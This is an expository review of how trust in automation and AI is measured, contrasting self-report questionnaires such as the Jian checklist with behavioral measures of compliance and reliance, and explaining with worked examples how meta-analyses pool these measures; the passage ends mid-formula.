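# Self-reported trust and behavioral reliance: how trust in automation and AI is measured, and what happens when meta-analyses combine the measures

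## Trust as an attitude, reliance as an action, and how studies are pooled

Researchers in psychology, engineering and computer science study how people come to trust machines that take over part of their work, and what people then do with those machines. The machines include autopilots, factory controllers, alarms, robots, driverless cars and now AI systems that recommend decisions. Several teams have combined the experiments in meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. A meta-analysis is easiest to interpret if its studies measured the same thing, but studies of trust in automation often didn't. Some researchers use questionnaires, while others count how often people follow the machine.

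An operator in the control room of a chemical plant has an alarm that warns her when the pressure in a tank climbs too high. A researcher who wants to know whether she trusts the alarm can ask her to rate her trust from 1 to 7, ask whether she would act on the alarm the next time it sounded, or wait until it sounds and watch what she does. She might rate her trust at 6, say that she would certainly act, and then stay at her desk because a second problem has come up. A study could publish any of these three results under the heading "trust".

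### From belief to behavior

Automation researchers most often cite the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which describes it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a machine or another person acting on her behalf. Under this definition, if an operator could check every alarm instantly and effortlessly, or if a missed alarm could do no harm, she would not need to trust the alarms. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) argue in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* that a study without vulnerability measures confidence rather than trust, which is a problem for laboratory experiments whose participants have nothing at stake.

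Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, choosing this over several other definitions. Some earlier writers had described trust as an expectation about what another party will do. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention. Their definition came from research on organizations and became the most widely used. Others defined trust as behavior itself, or as the state of risk that a person's behavior puts her in.

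To reconcile differing definitions of trust, Lee and See used a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In this framework, beliefs form the basis of attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior as far as circumstances allow. For example, an operator believes that an alarm was right on nine of the last ten occasions. Partly for that reason, she thinks well of it, and this evaluation is her trust. She intends to check the tank when the alarm next sounds, and whether she then does so is her behavior.

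Other factors can affect that last step. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, and cases where the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. In Lee and See's account, trust therefore guides reliance but does not completely determine it. They also argue against defining trust as an intention or a behavior, because a researcher who does so may attribute to trust the effects of other things that change what people do.

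Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Vereschak and colleagues give the example of a patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. The patient may trust the advice but lack the money to follow it, or may follow it without trusting it because there is no other option. Studies of AI contain similar cases. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health advice from language models, repeats Lee and See's distinction and cites experimental evidence that task complexity and uncertainty affected people's reliance on AI systems but not their trust in them. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, apparently because social barriers kept them from approaching the experts. That finding comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how common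 it is.

Lee and See also write that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. The useful question is whether the link between trust and reliance is strong enough for a measure of one to substitute for a measure of the other.

### One word, several uses

Attitudinal trust is a person's judgment that a system will help her in an uncertain situation. Researchers measure it by self-report, often with the Jian checklist, a 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Behavioral reliance covers measured actions such as using a system, following its advice, or handing work to it.

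A trust intention, meaning a stated willingness to use or follow a system, falls between an attitude and an action. It goes further than a general evaluation, but it is not observed behavior. Researchers typically measure it by asking people whether they would accept an AI system's recommendation, share a task with it, or leave a decision to it. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, found trust treated as a belief, an attitude, an intention, and a behavior in the literature on AI.

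Propensity to trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which researchers measure before the person has any experience with the system under study. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes it as stable over time but less influential as the person gets to know a particular machine. For example, an operator who dislikes automation in general may still come to trust an alarm that works well.

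Published papers use terms differently, and many do not define them. Of the 83 papers on AI-assisted decisions that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, only 22 defined trust, and they used 11 different definitions. Terms for behavior also vary. Lee and See use "reliance" for the whole class of actions. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, calls the whole class "dependence" because Joachim Meyer had given "reliance" a narrower sense in 2004. For Meyer, reliance means refraining from action when the system signals that all is well, and compliance means acting when the system raises an alert. Vereschak and colleagues define the two words differently from Meyer, and do so inconsistently. Early in their survey, reliance means following a recommendation and compliance means asking for one, but later the meanings are reversed.

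Some researchers call counts of followed recommendations "behavioral trust". Vereschak and colleagues prefer "trust-related behavioral measures" because an observer cannot always infer the attitude from the action. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe another scheme, in which "perceived" trust comes from subjective feedback, "demonstrated" trust from behavior, and "actual" trust from a mix of both. When an abstract uses only the word "trust", readers cannot tell which of these the study measured.

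Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, show how measuring trust in different ways can make findings appear to conflict. Their field, explainable AI, develops methods that make an AI system's decisions understandable to people, and its experiments disagree on whether explanations raise trust. In one experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with a machine's prediction to help them. Explanations increased trust, which Lai and Tan defined as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the prediction. In another, Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions and found that explanations did not change trust, as measured by a survey scale. Both results could be right, since the first concerns an action and the second an attitude. The tasks also differed, so these two experiments alone cannot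 show whether the choice of measure explains the different results.

Some philosophers argue that we can only rely on machines, not trust them. As Scharowski and colleagues report the argument, trust involves accepting that another party might betray us, and an object that doesn't understand our vulnerability cannot betray us. Lee and See's definition mostly avoids this dispute because it concerns what the person thinks of the machine and doesn't require the machine to have intentions.

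### Correlations, differences and averages

Patton objects that researchers who use dependence to measure trust treat the two as if they had a correlation of 1. A correlation, written r, shows how closely two measures rise and fall together across people. It ranges from −1 (one goes down exactly as the other goes up) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (one goes up exactly as the other goes up).

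Suppose five operators rate their trust at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and then act on 11, 10, 14, 13 and 12 of the next 20 alarms. The mean rating is 4 and the mean count is 12. Multiplying each operator's deviation from the mean rating by her deviation from the mean count gives five products that add up to 5. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the ratings and 10 for the counts, so the correlation is r = 5/√(10 × 10) = 0.5.

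The square of r is the share of variance, or spread, that the two measures have in common. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means that they share 25% of their variance, as the textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* points out, so the operators' ratings leave three quarters of the variance in their actions unexplained. At r = 0.15, the shared variance is only about 2%.

Many experiments compare groups instead. One group of operators gets an alarm with high system reliability, meaning that it is usually right, and another gets a less reliable alarm. The groups' mean trust ratings might be 5.0 and 4.4, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of 1.2 within each group. The standardized difference, d, is then (5.0 − 4.4) / 1.2 = 0.5. If the groups act on 16 and 15 out of 20 alarms on average, with a standard deviation of 4, d for behavior is 0.25.

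Because d has no units, a result measured in rating-scale points and one measured in number of alarms can enter the same calculation. This is useful when two questionnaires have different scales but measure the same thing. However, a reader can't tell from a d of 0.25 alone whether it came from a questionnaire or a count. For two groups of equal size, a d can also be converted to an r with the formula r = d / √(d² + 4), so a d of 0.5 is an r of about 0.24. Meta-analyses of trust use both group comparisons and correlations. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) contains 164 effect sizes from pairwise comparisons in 30 studies and 63 correlational ones from 16 studies.

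The next step is to average. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for reviews of medical research, describe the pooled effect as a weighted average: multiply each study's effect by its weight, add the results, and divide by the sum of the weights. The usual weight is 1 divided by the square of the study's standard error, a measure of how far chance in sampling is likely to have thrown the estimate off. Large studies have small standard errors and so count for more. Here are three invented studies of how much a better alarm raises "trust":

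| Study | What it recorded | d | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Questionnaire | 0.60 | 0.10 | 100 |
| B | Questionnaire | 0.50 | 0.20 | 25 |
| C | Alarms acted on | 0.10 | 0.20 | 25 |

The weighted sum is 60 + 12.5 + 2.5 = 75, and dividing by the total weight of 150 gives a pooled effect of 0.50. This is higher than the plain average of 0.40 because study A is large and gets more weight.

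Heterogeneity is variation in effects beyond what chance in sampling would produce. One way to gauge it is to square each study's distance from 0.50, multiply by the study's weight and add up the results, which gives 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. Chance alone would produce about 2, one less than the number of studies. The excess of 3 is 60% of the total, and this percentage is called I². It is very rough with only three studies, and Deeks and colleagues warn against using fixed cut-offs to interpret it.

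The common response to heterogeneity is a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and estimates the average and spread of those effects. In the example, a standard version of the method gives an average of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for the true effects, so most of them would lie between about 0.04 and 0.83. Readers often see only the average and its confidence interval. That interval describes uncertainty about the average, and with enough studies it can be very narrow even when the true effects vary widely.

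A moderator is a feature of studies that changes the size of the effect. The obvious candidate in the table is the type of measure. The two questionnaire studies average 0.58 and the behavioral study, study C, found 0.10, so the pooled 0.50 describes neither type. But comparisons between groups of studies are observational, even when every study is an experiment. Nobody assigned measures to studies at random, and study C may also have had a harder task or more experienced operators.

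Deeks and colleagues add that when studies define or measure their outcomes differently, heterogeneity suggests that they are not all estimating the same quantity, but does not necessarily mean that the true effect varies. In the invented example, the better alarm might raise attitudinal trust by the same amount in every study, and study C's figure might be low only because it measured something else. A random-effects model would treat this difference as random variation that follows a bell curve, and would not explain it.

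There is still a respectable case for pooling the measures. Critics have long complained that meta-analysis combines apples and oranges, and Deeks and colleagues reply that this may be fine if the question is about fruit. If attitudes strongly shape intentions and intentions reliably become actions, then trust ratings, stated intentions and following an alarm are all reasonable signs of one underlying thing, and averaging over them loses little. If those links are weak, the average depends on which measures the researchers chose, and a different mix would change it even if people and machines stayed the same. Readers often cannot check the mix because, as Kohn and colleagues observe, meta-analyses report aggregate results and do not always make clear which measures lie behind them. The question for this literature is therefore what an average over measures called "trust" means if they respond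 to different things.

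## Trust questionnaires and single-item ratings

Most researchers who study trust in machines measure it by asking people. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Ueno and colleagues that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. A meta-analysis that pooled only these studies would still mix different measures, because trust questionnaires differ a good deal in content. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) found 62 different instruments in 173 experiments with self-reported trust in machines. The most common, the Jian checklist, appeared in 21.7% of the experiments. In a third of the experiments, the researchers used a questionnaire they had put together themselves.

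### How Jian and colleagues built their checklist

Earlier questionnaires took their questions from theories of trust, but Jian, Bisantz and Drury wanted to start from what people mean by the word. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) describe three steps in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force that preceded the 2000 article.

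They gathered 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri, and asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English which ones were related to trust. The students also wrote their own descriptions of trust and distrust, which provided more words. The team dropped words that most of the students considered unrelated to trust, and ambiguous ones such as "assertion". But they kept the words from earlier questionnaires, including "familiarity", which the students had rated as unrelated. That left 96 words.

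Next, 120 people at the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some rated the words for trust in general, some for trust between people, and some for trust in automated systems. The team kept the 15 words with the strongest positive links to trust and the 15 with the strongest negative links.

In the third step, 30 people rated the similarity of every possible pair of these words, 435 pairs, on a scale from "totally different" to "almost the same". The team then used cluster analysis to group words that people considered alike. The analyst has to choose how fine the groups are, and the team chose a level that gave about as many groups as an earlier analysis of the ratings. This produced 12 groups for automated systems, and the team wrote one statement for each.

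The table shows the statements and the words they are based on. The last two columns give the answers of an imaginary operator who has worked with a new pressure alarm for a week.

| Statement | Words behind it | Her answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is deceptive | deception, lie, falsity, betray, misleading, phony, cheat | 1 | 7 |
| The system behaves in an underhanded manner | sneaky, steal | 1 | 7 |
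| I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | mistrust, suspicion, distrust | 3 | 5 |
| I am wary of the system | beware | 5 | 3 |
| The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | cruel, harm | 4 | 4 |
| I am confident in the system | assurance, confidence | 6 | 6 |
| The system provides security | security | 4 | 4 |
| The system has integrity | honor, integrity | 4 | 4 |
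| The system is dependable | fidelity, loyalty | 6 | 6 |
| The system is reliable | honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy, friendship, love | 6 | 6 |
| I can trust the system | entrust | 6 | 6 |
| I am familiar with the system | familiarity | 2 | 2 |

Respondents rate each of the 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements express distrust, so researchers who want a single score subtract those ratings from 8 and then average all 12. The operator's ratings then total 60, which gives her a score of 5.0. Other researchers leave the distrust ratings as they are and report two scores, which for her would be 4.9 for trust and 2.8 for distrust.

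No participant in the three steps rated a machine they had used. Jian and colleagues called the checklist a proposal and said others should validate it by letting an automated system get worse and checking whether people's ratings and their use of the system fall together.

Reviewers for the HRI (human-robot interaction) Scale Database, in *Trust in Automation* (2025), credited the published checklist with 6 of 13 recommended steps of scale development. They found no definition of trust, no reliability figure, and no test of whether the checklist measures what it should. They also found no account of how the team turned words into sentences, which is a real gap because "love" and "friendship" are among the words behind the item "The system is reliable". They noted that the 12 groups seem to match the grouping for trust between people rather than the one for machines. Swapped figure captions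 may explain this, since the 1998 report's written description of the machine groups fits the checklist but the diagram with that label does not.

### One dimension or two

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension because words' average ratings for trust and distrust had a correlation of about −0.95. But that correlation was calculated across words, not across people judging a machine. It shows that a word like "loyalty" counts for trust about as strongly as it counts against distrust. The operator could agree with those word ratings and still rate her alarm as reliable while being wary of it, as she does in the table.

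Later teams tested the claim on people's ratings of particular systems. They used factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together across respondents. In 2008, Spain and colleagues had 60 students do a monitoring task with an automated aid. A model with two related factors, trust and distrust, fitted the ratings better than a model with one. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) describes that study and reports the same pattern in 503 completed checklists from six US Army experiments. After reverse-scoring, the trust items correlated with each other at 0.57 to 0.90 and the distrust items at 0.54 to 0.76, but trust items correlated with distrust items at only 0.25 to 0.54.

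Fewer than 100 people filled in those 503 checklists, many of them several times. When Wright and colleagues kept one checklist per person, the correlations between trust and distrust items rose to between 0.42 and 0.69, so the two sets of items were less distinct, though the analysis still found two factors. The team had also removed checklists with the same answer to most of the trust items and most of the distrust items because it considered them contradictory. Some probably came from careless respondents, but others may have come from people with high trust and high distrust at once, as a two-dimensional theory allows.

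In the largest of these tests, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people in the United States two short videos, one of a driverless car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot, for example, stated that 50 is bigger than 5000. The CFI, a common index of model fit, should be at least 0.95. It was 0.89 with one factor and 0.95 with two. The RMSEA, another index, should be below 0.06, and it improved only from 0.16 to 0.10. The two-factor model therefore fits clearly better, but not well by every standard. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately.

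McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors but kept the single score, noting that the split may be an artifact of wording because every distrust item is negatively worded and every trust item is positively worded. Razin and Feigh likewise urge caution about factors that only separate negative items from positive ones. Scharowski and colleagues have some evidence that trust and distrust are separate. Positive feelings correlated moderately with their trust score but only weakly with their distrust score, whereas opposite ends of a single scale should give correlations of the same size. This evidence isn't decisive, because people who tend to give high answers to any question would produce some of the same asymmetry.

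Whichever side is right, a study's trust score may or may not include five items about deception, suspicion and harm, so a meta-analyst has to check.

### Do the ratings run too high?

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) tested whether the checklist could bias answers and found that ratings leaned positive. Because the checklist is widely used, the problem could affect much of the literature.

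If everyone's rating is half a point too high, the difference between two groups stays the same, and so do d and any correlation. The error matters more when a researcher takes a mean of 5 as proof that people trust a system. Differences between groups would shrink, though, if ratings piled up near the top of the scale, where they have no room to rise. Kohn and colleagues mention earlier work in which the checklist was less sensitive than other measures, which would fit with such a ceiling effect.

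Despite the bias, people give low ratings to a system that plainly fails. In the video study by Scharowski and colleagues, the mean trust score was 2.0 for the failing chatbot and 2.1 for the failing car. Both failures were obvious, though, and the bias could still hide a smaller fault.

### The checklist for AI, and a version with three items

McGrath and colleagues ran four online studies of the checklist with participants in the United States. The participants read a short story about an AI system and imagined using it, but none of them used one in the studies.

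In Study 1, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or a virtual assistant that helps customers choose a phone plan. In half of the stories the system had performed well before, and in the other half it had performed badly. In one of the bad stories, for instance, the assistant had recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data, and the customer was stuck with it for six months. Study 2, with another 270 people, replaced the medical app with a flight-booking app and varied the system's integrity instead of its performance. In the low-integrity story about the phone plan assistant, it had listed plans from paying companies first without saying so.

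Trust scores were higher for the good systems in all six comparisons, and the effects were very large (d between 1.5 and 2.5). The stories differed starkly and participants had no other information, so effects in field studies should be much smaller.

After the checklist, participants answered three questions about whether they would follow the system's recommendation. McGrath and colleagues first predicted these answers from age, gender, education, propensity to trust, and whether the story was good or bad. These predictors accounted for 32% to 64% of the variance, and adding the trust score raised that to 70% to 88%.

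The link is strong, but the study's design made a strong link likely. Participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting, on similar seven-point scales, about the same few sentences of text. Anyone who had just called an assistant reliable would find it odd to say that she wouldn't follow its advice. The study also measured trust intention, not behavioral reliance, because participants had no advice to follow. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies of real behavior. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of measures of competent AI use, Verí (2026) adds that such scores are not direct evidence that a person can complete a task correctly.

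Twelve items take too long to answer repeatedly during a task, so the team also made a short form, the S-TIAS (Short Trust in Automation Scale). They compared the 12 items on how well each agreed with the rest and how well it predicted intentions. The short form keeps the three that did best, which are about confidence in the system, its reliability, and being able to trust it. It replaces "the system" with "the AI assistant". The short form predicts intentions, which is to be expected because the team chose its items partly for that.

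Studies 3 and 4 used the phone-plan stories to test the S-TIAS on 182 and 180 new people. In each study, about half filled in the full checklist and the rest filled in the S-TIAS.

| | Full checklist | S-TIAS |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of good versus bad performance (d) | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Effect of high versus low integrity (d) | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Variance in intentions added by trust score, performance study | 27% | 23% |
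| Variance in intentions added by trust score, integrity study | 19% | 37% |

The S-TIAS has no item about honesty or integrity, but people still rated a dishonest assistant much lower on it. Any kind of fault seems to lower people's general opinion of a system.

The first row matters most for pooling because the same stories had an effect of 1.6 on one measure of attitudinal trust and 2.1 on another. With about 90 people per form, a gap of that size could be due to chance. But differences between the items may also explain it. Bad advice on phone plans is a good reason to call an assistant unreliable but a weaker reason to call it underhanded, and averaging in items that barely respond to a fault makes the measured effect smaller.

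No participant filled in both forms, so these two studies provide no correlation between the forms. In Studies 1 and 2, where everyone answered all 12 items, each of the three chosen items correlated at 0.76 to 0.93 with the total of the other eleven. The item "I am familiar with the system" had the lowest correlation, at 0.33 to 0.39. Wright and colleagues also found that it fitted poorly and suggested that it should probably be removed. The seven students had rated this item's word as unrelated to trust. A person can be familiar with a machine without trusting it, for example because it often breaks down.

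### What other questionnaires ask

Kohn and colleagues describe the main alternatives. They range from two quick ratings to 40 items.

| Instrument | Items | What respondents judge |
|---|---|---|
| Muir and Moray's ratings | 2 | how much they trust the machine, on a 100-point scale, and how sure they are of that rating |
| Lee and Moray's trust scale | 4 | the machine's predictability and dependability, their faith in it, and their trust in it |
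| Körber's scale | 19 | reliability and competence, familiarity, how well they understand the system, the developers' intentions, trust |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) | 16 | the machine's performance and its moral qualities |
| Trust in Automated Systems Test (TOAST) | 9 | how well they understand the system, and how well it performs |
| Schaefer's scale | 40, or 14 in a short form | the percentage of the time that a robot will behave in certain ways |
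| Merritt and colleagues' propensity scale | 6 | their own tendency to trust machines in general |

Some of these scales don't measure trust as an attitude, which is how Lee and See define it. Propensity scales clearly don't, and Kohn and colleagues class TOAST as a measure of perceived trustworthiness, meaning the beliefs about a system that precede the attitude. The MDMT is meant for robots, and respondents may skip items that don't apply. An operator rating a pressure alarm could reasonably skip the items about moral qualities, but her score would then be based on different items from that of a colleague who answered them all.

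Some questionnaires have been tested less thoroughly than others. Körber added two items to his scale after he had finished the analysis, so the published checks don't cover them, as reviewers note in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). Razin and Feigh found no analysis of reliability or validity for 24% of the 62 instruments, and only a single index of measurement reliability for another 24%. Vereschak and colleagues estimate that in more than half of all publications in the field, researchers reword the better-tested instruments, for instance by writing "the artificial intelligence" in place of "the system".

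Razin and Feigh sorted the parts of 25 tested multi-part questionnaires into ten categories to see which questionnaires share content. The counts show how many of the 25 had a sound measure of each category.

| Category | Questionnaires |
|---|---|
| The system's capability | 19 |
| Whether it will support the user's goals | 15 |
| Trust, asked about directly | 14 |
| Shared understanding between user and system | 12 |
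| Intention to use it | 12 |
| Emotional response, such as liking or comfort | 11 |
| Faith in technology generally | 10 |
| Whether it will keep to norms and rules | 9 |
| Familiarity | 6 |
| Similarity to situations the user knows | 6 |

Razin and Feigh take this as a sign that the field is converging, which is mostly true for capability. But the table can also be read as evidence that the questionnaires still measure different things. Eleven of the 25 had no sound measure of trust as such. Twelve included an intention to use the system, so their total scores mix attitudinal trust with a trust intention. Ten included a general faith in technology, which is a form of propensity. The distrust items of the Jian checklist don't fit neatly into any category. Razin and Feigh describe them as an amorphous mixture, the reverse of both goal support and rule-keeping.

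Correlations between these kinds of self-report are mostly moderate. Razin and Feigh pooled results from studies that measured several categories at once. After controlling for other factors and correcting for publication bias, they found that shared understanding correlated at 0.52 with direct ratings of trust and at 0.42 with perceived capability. Even a correlation of 0.52 means that the two measures share about a quarter of their variance. Scales with more similar content agree better. Scharowski and colleagues found a strong but imperfect correlation between the checklist's trust items and a separate scale of trust in the situation at hand.

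Propensity to trust machines is less closely related to trust in a given system. In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, it correlated with checklist scores at only 0.13 to 0.37. In Study 1, the correlation was 0.41 to 0.67 when the system in the story had done well, but −0.09 to 0.15 when it had done badly. Propensity apparently has little bearing on trust in a particular machine once that machine has performed badly. A general tendency to trust other people was mostly unrelated to trust in the AI.

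### One operator, three scores

The operator with the new alarm shows how such differences arise within one person. She has seen it work and thinks it reliable, but she doesn't know what triggers it. She answers 6 on all three S-TIAS items, for a score of 6.0, but scores 5.0 on the full checklist. The extra items lower her score because she is wary, has known the alarm for only a week, and can't say what integrity would mean in an alarm.

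Now suppose she fills in a questionnaire similar to TOAST, with seven-point answers and equal weight for performance and understanding. She averages 6 on performance and 2 on understanding, so her score is 4.0, the middle of the scale. She gave all three sets of answers about the same alarm on the same afternoon, and her opinion did not change between them.

If an engineer explains to the operator how the alarm works, and her answers on understanding rise from 2 to 5 while her other answers stay the same, her TOAST-like score goes up by 1.5 points but her S-TIAS score doesn't change. Two research teams could therefore test the same explanation on the same operators and disagree about whether explanations raise trust, only because they used different questionnaires.

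### Asking once, with one question

Many researchers skip questionnaires and ask a single question, typically some version of "To what degree do you trust this system?" Razin and Feigh found single-question measures in 12.6% of their experiments and two-question measures in another 12.0%. Kohn and colleagues found that self-made scales, often with only one item, were the most common measure of any kind. Many users of Lee and Moray's four-item scale kept only the question about trust, perhaps because the answers on predictability and dependability had followed the same pattern.

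A single-item rating is short enough to repeat many times. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory task with an automated aid and marked their trust on a continuous line after every round. Using the 12-item Jian checklist instead would have required 480 answers per person. The repeated ratings made it possible to study how trust changed from one round to the next, including an outcome bias, a tendency to judge advice by how things turned out. A questionnaire given only at the end of the session would not have captured this. An even simpler method is to ask people only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since they were last asked.

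The usual objection concerns measurement reliability. Researchers mostly estimate it from how well the items of a questionnaire agree with each other, with an index called Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form, for k items with an average correlation of r̄:

alpha = k × r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

The checklist items in the studies by McGrath and colleagues had an average correlation of roughly 0.55, so alpha is 12 × 0.55 / (1 + 11 × 0.55) = 0.94, which is the value they report. Alpha can't be calculated for a single item because there are no correlations between items to average. A single rating may still be reliable, but its reliability is unknown, which makes it harder for meta-analysts to correct for measurement error. Researchers can ask the same question twice and compare the answers, but if these differ, trust itself may have changed in the meantime.

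Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) excluded single-item studies from their review, *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, on the grounds that several items even out random errors and better capture a concept with several sides. For trust, they distinguish a reasoned judgment of competence from an emotional bond.

The S-TIAS results suggest that a single item may lose little when a researcher wants only an overall judgment of trust. The scale's three items had an alpha of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them, so people answered them almost as if they were one question. Razin and Feigh regard an alpha above 0.95 as a sign of redundancy. The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because the sample mixed people who had read about a good assistant with people who had read about a bad one. Still, "I can trust the AI assistant" alone would likely have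 given much the same result. Kohn and colleagues note that a single rating of mental workload proved as accurate as much longer surveys. For a short measure of trust, they recommend taking an item from a tested scale instead of inventing one.

A harder problem is that respondents decide for themselves what "trust" means. On the checklist, "I can trust the system" follows ten other statements, on topics such as deception, harm and dependability, which give the word some context. When the item is used alone, one person may take "trust" to mean that the machine is usually right, and another that its makers are honest. This matters little when researchers track one person's ratings over time, as long as she keeps the same meaning throughout. It matters more when they compare different people's ratings, or when a meta-analyst averages ratings from an alarm study with ratings from a chatbot study.

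## Compliance, use and other behavioral measures

Counting what people do avoids this problem because nobody has to interpret the word "trust", but researchers still have to choose which actions to count. Kohn and colleagues list nine kinds of behavioral measure, ranging from acting on an alarm to investing money in a machine. In the survey by Vereschak and colleagues, 25 of the 66 quantitative papers used behavioral measures, and 18 of those counted how often people followed the system's recommendations.

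### Two responses to one alarm

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, which comes from *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), gives an operator with a pressure alarm two separate rates:

compliance rate = alarms she acts on / all alarms

reliance rate in Meyer's sense = silent cases in which she takes no action / all silent cases

Suppose that the alarm covers 1,000 cases, and that 100 of them involve a real fault:

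| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Alarm stays silent | 10 | 720 | 730 |

Alarms are correct in 90 of 270 cases, a positive predictive value of 33%, and silence is correct in 720 of 730 cases, a negative predictive value of 98.6%. System reliability is (90 + 720) / 1,000 = 81%, which is much higher than the accuracy of the alarms and lower than the accuracy of silence.

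False alarms are common in practice. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, attribute them to a fail-safe approach in which designers set the threshold low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible, with the result that most alarms are false.

An operator who knows these figures has good reason to ignore many alarms and still accept silence. Suppose she checks a second gauge whenever the alarm sounds and goes to the tank only if that gauge looks odd too. She acts on 90 of the 270 alarms (33%) and stays at her desk in all 730 silent cases (100%). A colleague who hasn't noticed that silence is more accurate than the alarms acts on 180 of the 270 alarms and stays at his desk in 487 of the 730 silent cases, 67% of each. If a researcher averages each person's two rates into one trust score, both operators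 get 67%, and the score doesn't show that she relies on silence more than on alarms.

### What mistakes cost

The best response also depends on the cost of errors. Assume for simplicity that the operator has only the alarm to go on, and that a check always finds a fault if there is one. Let p be the probability of a fault, M the cost of missing one and C the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile if

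p × M > C

After an alarm, the probability of a fault, p, is 1/3, so the operator should check if a missed fault costs more than 3 times as much as a check. When the alarm is silent, p is 10/730, or 1/73, so the operator should check only if a missed fault costs more than 73 times as much as a check. The table shows the best policy in three plants with the same alarm.

| A missed fault costs as much as | Best compliance rate | Best reliance rate in Meyer's sense |
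|---|---|---|
| 2 checks | 0% | 100% |
| 50 checks | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 checks | 100% | 0% |

Operators in the three plants could have the same accurate opinion of the alarm and give it the same trust ratings, even though one never acts on it and another checks the tank all day. A compliance rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports what was at stake. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review, still considers such rates useful for predicting what operators will do, because the rates require no assumptions about attitudes.

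### False alarms and misses

In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are correct, and reliance, in his sense, only on how often silence is correct. False alarms should therefore make people act on fewer alarms, and misses should make them less willing to accept silence, but neither error should affect the other response. Experiments have mostly confirmed the prediction about misses, but false alarms seem to affect both responses.

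In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students steered a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. One group watched the gauge unaided, and the other three each had a different automated alert. The first alert was perfect, the second gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but no misses, and the third had 32 misses but no false alarms. Both imperfect alerts were therefore 60% accurate overall.

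Students with the miss-prone alert responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect alert (0.41 seconds), so the misses had not affected compliance. Those with the false-alarm-prone alert averaged 1.69 seconds. That alert never missed a true event, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alert sounded. But they steered worse during silent periods than students with the perfect alert did, apparently because they kept checking the gauge.

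In the same experiment, when the alert was correctly silent, students agreed with it 92% of the time in the false-alarm group and 93% of the time with the perfect alert. From these response counts alone, a researcher would have concluded that false alarms did not affect reliance. The extra checking showed up in the steering task but not in the counts. With only about eight students per group, the size of these effects is uncertain.

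Another weakness of plain rates is that they include actions people would have taken without any system. In *The message matters*, a set of experiments on cancer detection with a computer aid, participants missed more cancers when the aid showed "No Recall" than when it showed "Recall". This comparison alone cannot show whether "No Recall" made people miss more cancers or "Recall" made them miss fewer.

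Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, dealt with this by measuring each person with and without the system. Sixty students searched blurred grids of numbers for the digit 3, which stood for a threat. In some blocks they had no help, and in others a red cue indicated a threat and a green cue indicated none. For each situation the team calculated c, the student's threshold for reporting a threat:

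c = −0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

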